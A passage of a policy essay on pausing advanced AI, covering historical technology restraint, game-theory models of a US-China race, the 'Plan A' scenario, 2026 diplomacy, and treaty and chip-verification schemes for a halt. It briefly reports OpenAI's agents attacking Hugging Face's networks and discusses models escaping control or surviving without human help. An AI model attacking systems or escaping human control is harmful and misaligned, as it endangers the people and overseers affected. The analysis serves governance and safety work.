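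Disgust, like a treaty, can help deter people from using a technology. Many biologists could become famous by cloning a baby, but they would lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. Visible facilities matter mainly because they make it easier to catch others who break a ban. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant far more easily than a laboratory that grows anthrax, which helps to explain why the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long.

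The recombinant-DNA pause had few of these advantages. It succeeded because the field was small, its members mostly knew one another, a handful of public agencies paid for the work, and there was hardly any industry yet to object. If biologists had raised the alarm in 1984, after companies had invested heavily in the method, stopping would have been much harder.

### Unprofitable or forgotten

A sceptic can say that people abandoned most of these technologies because they weren't worth having, which took no self-control. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding, OGAS was expensive, and nobody had a use for a ten-gigaton bomb. On this view, the list shows only that people give up bad ideas, and it is no evidence that they could refuse a technology as valuable as AI.

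The objection explains many of the cases, but not all. Grace lists valuable work that people slowed out of caution or on ethical grounds. For about 30 years, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills roughly 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody resists it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year, but no one made a serious effort to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939. This shows how slowly people may take up a good idea, but AI was already getting wide attention by 2026.

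Maas replies that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because new weapons appear in history books while weapons nobody built become footnotes, if anyone recorded them. He thinks they also misread the cases they know of, by assuming that a government which gave something up must have found that it would not work. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he argues that in a few cases the real motives included fear of the risks, treaty commitments and public pressure, and that the record is better than many people expected at the time.

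He is right that such a bias exists, but a list of restrained technologies is also biased, because it leaves out those that people tried and failed to stop. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several great powers refused to renew the promise in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the American government against developing the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead, because the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable one by 1955.

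Measuring how often restraint works would require a list of every technology that a serious group tried to stop and what became of each. A count of successes cannot give that rate, however many forgotten examples historians add, but it can disprove the claim that restraint never happens. Many people seem to believe that claim, and von Neumann's fourth reason comes close to it.

### How AI compares

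Weak demand was the condition most closely linked to long restraint, and demand for AI is very strong. Maas noted in 2022 that unilateral restraint had been easier when a technology needed many years of work, with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model, and the income helps to pay for the next. Maas also listed ownership by a single institution and public aversion as conditions that made restraint easier, and thought both were weaker or absent in AI. Ownership is still divided among several American and Chinese companies, though public aversion has grown since he wrote.

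The comparison with nuclear weapons also has well-known gaps, which Hatz lists: AI is useful throughout the economy, private companies do most of the work, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. General usefulness may be the most serious of these, because it brings back von Neumann's problem of separating the lions from the lambs, or harmful technology from useful technology. When a country cancels a nuclear weapons program, nobody outside a few governments loses anything, but a halt to more capable AI would be a loss for doctors, programmers and investors as well as the military.

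AI shares some helpful features with the successful cases. The data centres that train the most capable models are easier to find than an anthrax laboratory. There are also substitutes, since people could keep using current models and develop specialised ones, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Substitutes also matter for Bostrom's conjecture, which is about capabilities. If specialised systems could cure most diseases, people would obtain that capability without a general superintelligence.

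Demand for AI also isn't quite the same as demand for superintelligence. Customers want a system that does what they ask. If evidence convinced governments and investors that the next generation of models would probably escape control, they would have a reason to stop similar to Nixon's reason for giving up a weapon that could infect his own troops. At present they disagree about whether such evidence exists. The incidents of 2026 led companies to stop for a few weeks, and the repairs they made during that time removed the most obvious reason to stop for longer.

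Grace suspects that people often treat any such pressure, however small, as overwhelming, and so assume that a halt that can't last for ever can't last at all. The halts described above lasted for weeks, months and decades. Seven months was enough for biologists to agree on rules and begin developing safer bacteria, because they already knew roughly what they had to do. AI researchers don't yet know how to align a superintelligence, so they would probably need a longer pause, and the pressure to resume is far stronger in their field.

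## Whether rival states could agree to stop

A pause long enough to solve alignment would have to include at least the United States and China, because nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Either government might prefer that nobody build a superintelligence but keep working on one because it expects the other to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens and what might change it.

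### The race as a game

Suppose two equally capable countries must each decide whether to race or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the contest is worth 0 to each on average. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by C. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 25% if both do.

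| What a country and its rival do | Country's average payoff | With C = 30 | With C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival stops | 10 − 0.2C | 4 | −10 |
| It stops, the rival races | −10 − 0.2C | −16 | −30 |
| Both race | −0.25C | −7.5 | −25 |

With C = 30, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival stops, a country gets 4 by racing and 0 by stopping. If the rival races, it gets −7.5 by racing and −16 by stopping. So both race and get −7.5 each, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop is worthless because each country gains by breaking it even when the other keeps it.

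With C = 100, a country whose rival stops gets 0 by stopping and −10 by racing, so it no longer prefers to race. But if the rival races, the country still does slightly better by racing (−25) than by stopping (−30). Both stopping is now a stable outcome, since neither country gains by switching alone, but both racing is also stable for the same reason.

The change comes where racing against a rival that has stopped pays exactly nothing:

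10 − 0.2C = 0, so C = 50

Below 50, a country would break a pause even if it were certain that its rival was keeping it. Above 50, it would keep the pause if it trusted the rival enough. If q is the chance it gives to the rival stopping, then stopping is the better choice when

q > (10 − 0.05C) / (0.15C)

The trust a country needs is 78% when C is 60 and 33% when C is 100. Once C passes 200 it needs none, because it would stop even if the rival were sure to race. That threshold is high because a second racer adds only five percentage points to the danger, so stopping alone removes little of it.

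The two cases differ only in how bad each government expects a catastrophe to be. Evidence of danger can therefore turn a race that neither side would leave into one that both would leave together. Beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe also matter. A government that accepted C = 100 but gave a lone racer only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe would expect to gain 5 by continuing to race after its rival had stopped.

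Both governments have to believe it, though. If one estimates the loss at 30 and the other at 100, the first will race, and the second will expect this and race too.

### Whether self-interest could lead to a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. It responds to critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence would always be against a state's interest. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, had pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

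In their model, each of two states either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. Winning safely is worth 1. Four other quantities decide what the states do:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far one state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** is how much the loser misses out on. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well.
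- **The cost of losing control (C)** is measured against the value of a safe win, so C = 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good.
- **Uncertainty about the technology (σ)** makes the result of the race less predictable.

The leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses improves its chances, because it saves the time that safety work would have taken. If P is a state's own chance of winning when both choose alike, it will keep a pause that its rival is keeping as long as

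C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 both pause, which they call Safe Harmony. The simple game has the same three stages, with thresholds of 50 and 200.

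The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is clearly ahead. If its lead gives that state an 88% chance of winning and C is 3, it pauses whatever the other state does, since racing would add a large risk to a contest it will probably win anyway. The state behind races because it has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners.

A pause is easier to sustain when winning is worth less. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold between equals, from about 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, because a state that cuts corners can no longer be confident of winning.

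The argument is a sound reply to anyone who says that racing is always rational, but it is less convincing as a sign that a moratorium is near. In the model, a state can still win after both have paused, and without risk, so the "pause" is closer to building superintelligence carefully than to giving it up. The model also sets the speed a racer gains equal to the safety it gives up. It can therefore represent a government that thinks racing would be both fast and almost safe, as some do, only as one that treats catastrophe as a small loss. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, not of the officials who would decide.

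Roussel and colleagues do offer evidence that governments and the public are becoming more worried. They cite the expert letters of 2023 and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. They also cite a later poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety tests with the American government. The next month 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. By May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

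However, single polls with different questions do not establish a trend, and most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. Any trend can also reverse, as when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each state as a single decision-maker, while a real president has to think about the next election. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more countries in the race.

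### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

In both games the countries choose once, but a real pause would last for years, and either side could break it at any time. In the November 2026 paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how long each country would have to respond if the other broke the pause.

In Gan's model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work, for example by reading its papers or stealing its methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

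A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose that the leader is 6 points ahead on some scale of capability and that both countries advance by one point a month. The follower gets 0.8 of its monthly point by copying and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower does not catch up in six months, because there is less and less left to copy. With 3 points to go it copies only 0.4 a month, and near the end it has to do almost everything itself. It takes about 12 months in all. In general the time is

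T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example, δ is about 0.13 and u is 4.

The 12-month figure and the six-month lag are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan then worked out how much diffusion would make both true. The answer, 81% of the follower's early progress, was not measured in any real country. The model also assumes that the follower's own research is equivalent to what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, which seems low for a country like China, with several companies near the frontier.

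A leader that stopped alone would thus have about a year before it lost its lead. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause spent on safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This assumes the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless. Without this assumption, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%, because the follower keeps developing AI and may cause the catastrophe itself.

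Gan also tests a rule much like Amodei's speed limit that requires a country's researchers to use a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the danger from the leader's own AI, but when only the leader adopts it and the follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 87%. The delay comes mostly late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower nearly catch up. This result depends on one set of assumptions, but it supports Amodei's view that limits on American companies would need foreign agreement before long.

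### Why the time to respond gets shorter

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks, because both countries keep building data centres to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that broke the agreement after two years could therefore do research four times as fast as when the agreement began.

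In the simplified example, the follower's own research would then add 0.8 points a month instead of 0.2, so the follower would catch up in about five months instead of 12. In Gan's full model, the time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret follower to catch up | Detections a month needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
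| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a game in which each country compares four outcomes. Cooperating is worth 2.5 to it, an unanswered breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other breaks out 0.6. If the other side discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the two are in an open race. The condition that an agreement must meet then follows in three steps:

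1. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if nobody notices in time and loses 1.5 if somebody does. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.
2. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. A shorter window thus requires more monitoring.
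3. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27 × m. Neither will pay for m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556, which is one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, so the two countries would let it lapse, even though neither had cheated and the visible gap had not changed. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. The date varies considerably with the terms and the rivals.

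| Change to the main case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each verifies the other's | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

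Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start, because the countries would then need a window of nearly 14 months and they have only 12.

A follower catches up sooner when the rivals are more alike. If it had as much compute as the leader and started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in Gan's main case. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement between such rivals possible, at least at first. China may be closer to this case than to the main one. If so, cheap inspection is more important than it appears from Gan's headline figures.

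### What the dates are worth

Gan acknowledges assuming nearly all the inputs. Gan had no evidence to guide the values that the two governments place on survival and on control of the future, and chose the monitoring cost of 27 for illustration. The dates follow from those choices and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

The results also change sharply when Gan sets the game's risks to match the scenario's, where racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather let a cheating rival get ahead than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing at full speed carries only about a 25% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less to both sides and the agreement fails almost immediately.

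Monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would still miss a secret programme 68% of the time, because it only has to make cheating not worth the risk. That may be enough for a government that weighs the risk as Gan's governments do, but a leader who was reckless or misjudged the odds would probably get away with cheating. A public that feared extinction would surely want better protection.

Gan may overstate the urgency by assuming that a country loses its position as soon as a rival passes its frozen level of AI. In the main case, the leader would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated. A breakout would then be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm, perhaps by attacking the leader's data centres.

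The direction of the result is much more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing while capability stays frozen, the later a state cheats, the faster it can advance. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, so the model leaves out the most obvious remedy, an agreement that also limits how many chips each side installs or sets what happens to them if the agreement fails.

Trust matters here too, because even when monitoring is cheap and the window is long, both countries racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's game, as it was in the simple one with C = 100. These conditions make an agreement possible but don't guarantee that the countries will choose it.

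### Plan A

Gan's model tests a proposal from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 the group, known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which an uncontrolled race goes badly, published a long scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. *AI 2040* explains that the new scenario is called "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it to 2040.

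Under the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They keep developing AI at a limited rate until 2035, when it matches the best human experts at almost every task. Then they stop making it more capable for about five years while safety research continues. During the pause, each side declares its compute and trains models only in data centres that the other can inspect, and researchers work in the open. The agreement would later extend to every country with a major AI programme or a role in making chips.

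*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours* (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), describes a plan in which each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others, without a world regulator. Kokotajlo said in the interview that he now thinks the United States should start with rules at home and then invite China to match them. If China refused, the United States could drop the rules before it had lost much of its lead. Gan's model supports this up to a point, since a leader that is a year ahead has enough time to hold back briefly while it negotiates.

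The five-year pause fits Gan's results badly, because none of the dates in Gan's main example is close to 60 months. If compute doubled every six months throughout the pause, it would grow about a thousandfold. In the simplified example above, a follower that broke out at the end would then catch up in less than a month.

Plan A's partial answer is to make progress reversible. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy the chips the other had added under it. The two countries might fit new chips with switches that the rival controls, or build new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, for instance, so that each could destroy the other's buildings without starting a war. The plan's name for this arrangement is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", according to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*.

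If this worked, a country that cheated late in the pause would lose most of the compute that made late cheating attractive, so its progress would be much slower. But the measure would have to work even on chips that the country had hidden or whose switches it had disabled. By 2035 hospitals, banks and armies might also depend on the same data centres, so a government might hesitate to carry out the threat, and its rival would know this.

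Open research could also have mixed effects. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time it needs without fearing that the other will cut corners. Openness makes it much harder to hide a new method, and outside experts could check safety claims. But it would also narrow the gap between the two countries before the pause began, and in Gan's model rivals that are closer together have less time to respond.

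Like other forms of pacing, Plan A still ends in superintelligence. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* says that the long-term aim is to hand control to AI systems, perhaps in 2040, once people are fairly sure that the systems are aligned with human interests. The AI Futures Project rejected a permanent halt, which it calls "Plan S", partly because the longer a pause lasts, the more likely someone is to secretly break it. Gan's clock is a more exact version of that argument, and it also applies to Plan A's five years, though less strongly than to a permanent halt.

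### What the United States and China have agreed

Nothing the two governments had agreed by December 2026 comes close to Plan A. Their leaders had met three times that year, and AI came up each time. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, officials discussed AI as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called this their first dialogue on AI under that arrangement (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

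After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American one calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are discussing machines far beyond human ability.

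The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described his hopes for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

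Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said on American television that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. This agreement is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the new agreement, so it would be hard to hold either side to it.

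These steps could prevent some accidents. If AI agents from one country attacked the other's networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. Regular talks could also build some of the trust that the games require. But none of the agreements limits what either country may build or lets one country inspect the other's data centres.

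Both governments have also rejected slowing down. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September and Altman agreed, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI. The accusation had some basis, since a Chinese reader could reasonably take his plan as a proposal to pause while America was ahead.

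Trump dismissed the fears as well. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes him telling Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax" and that the United States had to beat China. In Shenzhen he said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but that people had to watch it carefully. In the simple game, a president who means this puts either the harm from a catastrophe or its probability close to zero, and would race even against a rival that had stopped.

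Public statements don't reliably show what governments believe. A government that expects to negotiate has a reason to look unworried, because a frightened country will accept worse terms. Chinese officials have taken the danger more seriously at home than the spokesman's words suggest. Mint reports that in September China's internet regulator updated its safety framework to stress the need to monitor whether AI might develop beyond human control.

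The most immediate dispute is over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. In Gan's model, slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout, so such controls could make an agreement easier to enforce. They could also make it harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept a pause that would preserve an American lead while the United States tries to widen it. The two countries' leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but neither had publicly proposed a pause.

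## What enforcing a halt would require

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable models, each would need a way to know that the other, and everyone else, had stopped. The most detailed plan for this comes from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on its articles. It predates the incidents of 2026.

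Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its governing council. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would restrict the two main ways of making new models more capable: more compute and better algorithms.

### The limit on training

Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does when it trains a model. Countries would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (a million billion billion). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23.

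These limits would prevent companies from training new frontier models and from retraining some existing ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a company could not legally train it again. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

Without the limit on further training, a company could keep improving an old model indefinitely. A company might also split one large run into several small ones, so inspectors would have to add up all the training a developer had done on a model.

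### Finding and watching the chips

To prevent secret training, countries would move AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they do about 8 × 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so they would take 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The owner of one small cluster could therefore do little harm at first.

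A group of owners might do more by linking their clusters over the internet. A hundred of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days if they lost no time in communication. In practice they would lose a lot of time, but AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train across distant sites. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled group might disguise its traffic.

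Countries would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace, since they leave few records. Governments might also refuse to open military data centres, or stockpile chips if they expected a ban.

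New chips are easier to track because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Tracking would stop working if many more countries learned to make advanced chips. Barnett thinks a simpler manufacturing method could also undermine it, but that this is unlikely soon because new methods have historically taken decades to mature.

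Inspectors would then have to tell whether a chip was training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues propose giving them continuous physical access at first, and later building tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder, because a model spends much of its time during it producing trial answers, which looks similar to serving customers. If countries lost confidence in the monitors, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but then nobody could use the AI that the treaty was supposed to leave available.

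### Why a fixed limit weakens

Even if everyone obeyed the limit on compute, it would permit more capable models every year as algorithms became more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold yearly gain, while Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold. If the yearly factor is g, a run at the limit L will match what takes X operations today after

t = ln(X/L) / ln(g) years

The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second for five months, the total would be about 10^27 operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

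| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a run of 10^24 matches one of 10^27 today | Time that 16 H100s would need, two years into the halt, for what takes 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 38 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 5 months |
| 10 times | 3 years | 15 days |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 10 hours |

Governments could keep lowering the limit. With a threefold gain each year, they would have to cut it to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep it equally strict. Sixteen H100s could reach that figure in six days, so inspectors would also have to look for much smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

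The table assumes that new methods help small models as much as large ones, which may be too pessimistic. A halt would also prevent the large experiments through which developers discover some methods. But progress can be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single design, the transformer used in today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. That is nearly two years of gains at the usual rate.

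This is why the treaty would also restrict research. Countries would ban work on making general AI more capable and on methods that would defeat the monitoring, such as better ways to train across many small sites. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for officials to interview. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

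The first row of the table shows that if such a ban cut the yearly gain to 1.2 times, the limit would hold back Astra's level of capability for decades instead of about six years. But ideas are harder to inspect than chips. Researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, or a government could hide a small team inside a classified programme.

AI that does research would be a worse problem, because interviewing people would not reveal what the AI had discovered. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before such systems existed, but by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI partly had them. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control some uses of existing models, which the draft largely avoids doing.

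### Answering a breach

The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Accusers would therefore not have to prove what a developer intended, but an honest mistake could start a crisis. Its process for settling disputes is supposed to prevent needless retaliation.

Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. If one of them started a dangerous project anyway, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the work by other means. Barnett is more explicit and says that extreme cases might require military force. He expects leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI projects to be willing to stop other people's. That willingness is plausible when the target is a small country, but much less so when it is a nuclear power that could retaliate.

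Force can also fail. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more people and money into a secret nuclear programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. Scher and colleagues could not accept a similar record for superintelligence, because they think a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

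### Chips that cannot train

The treaty's monitors would have to keep watching chips that could return to training at any time. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed a different solution in a working paper. Under their "hardwired" pause, factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can only run existing models. The researchers think the pause could last about ten years.

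The idea depends on a physical difference between running a model and training one. When a chip runs a finished model, data passes through the network in one direction and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. To train a model, the chip must also work backwards from each error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then change the weights. Holliday explains that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training. It could also block any model that had not passed a safety standard.

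Some of these chips would go further and have a model's weights built into their circuits, where nobody could change them. The Next Platform (2026) reported in February that the start-up Taalas was launching such a chip after spending only $30 million on research and development. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutes, proposes a related design to save energy. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that few customers want these chips today because developers often replace their models. A pause would remove that drawback.

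Building the weights into a chip would make cheating much harder, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct. If someone found a dangerous flaw in the model, its owner might have to replace the chip, and Taalas claims that it needs about two months to put a new model into hardware. Chips that load their weights from memory are easier to update but easier to misuse. In 2023, for example, researchers at Princeton adjusted language models without the backward step. Their method is slow, but it shows that removing that step from a chip may not prevent all training.

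The plan relies on the same narrow supply chain as the treaty. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets their mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard for a factory to acquire one secretly. Fithian says that China can build the second-best kind of machine but still needs foreign parts. He thinks that if China openly refused to join, other countries could slow it down a lot but perhaps not stop it.

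Inspectors looking for secret AI chips might learn most from the later stages of production. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that four AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Packaging joins a processor to the fast memory that large models need. The same companies used only 12% of the most advanced processor production, which also supplies phones and other computers. An unexplained order for packaging or memory would therefore be a clearer sign of secret AI chips than one for processors.

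Chips already sold would be harder to control. Owners would have to register them and accept monitoring until enough inference-only chips were available, then phase out the old ones. Fithian argues that businesses leave long paper trails for such expensive equipment, partly because they must declare it to claim large tax deductions. Those records would help trace chips owned by companies, but not chips held by smugglers or governments.

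David Krueger, an AI researcher who worked on the paper and campaigns for a moratorium, is very optimistic about the search. He writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If the world had 20 million chips, the remaining 0.1% would be 20,000, a fifth of the number that Fithian thinks trained Astra. If efficiency tripled each year, those 20,000 could do the same job in the same time after about a year and a half. One owner would have to hold nearly all of them, which is unlikely if they are scattered among smugglers but possible if a government hid them.

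Better algorithms weaken this plan too, because, as Fithian and his co-authors acknowledge, the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Developers might also get more out of existing models by letting them reason for longer, which an inference-only chip would allow.

The main advantage of replacing the chips is that cheating successfully would take much longer. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends designing a pause around that delay and gives the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. The deal was supposed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. The United States left it in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. If a president left the AI treaty the same way, the country would still have its training chips and could restart at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that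 if countries had instead scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The hardwired pause falls in between, because it would remove the training chips but leave the factories.

### How governments could lose the option

Both plans assume conditions that may not last. Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, such as AI companies' political influence, but would have difficulty reversing six, including the spread of chips. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches to AI that need less compute, the creation of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive without human help.

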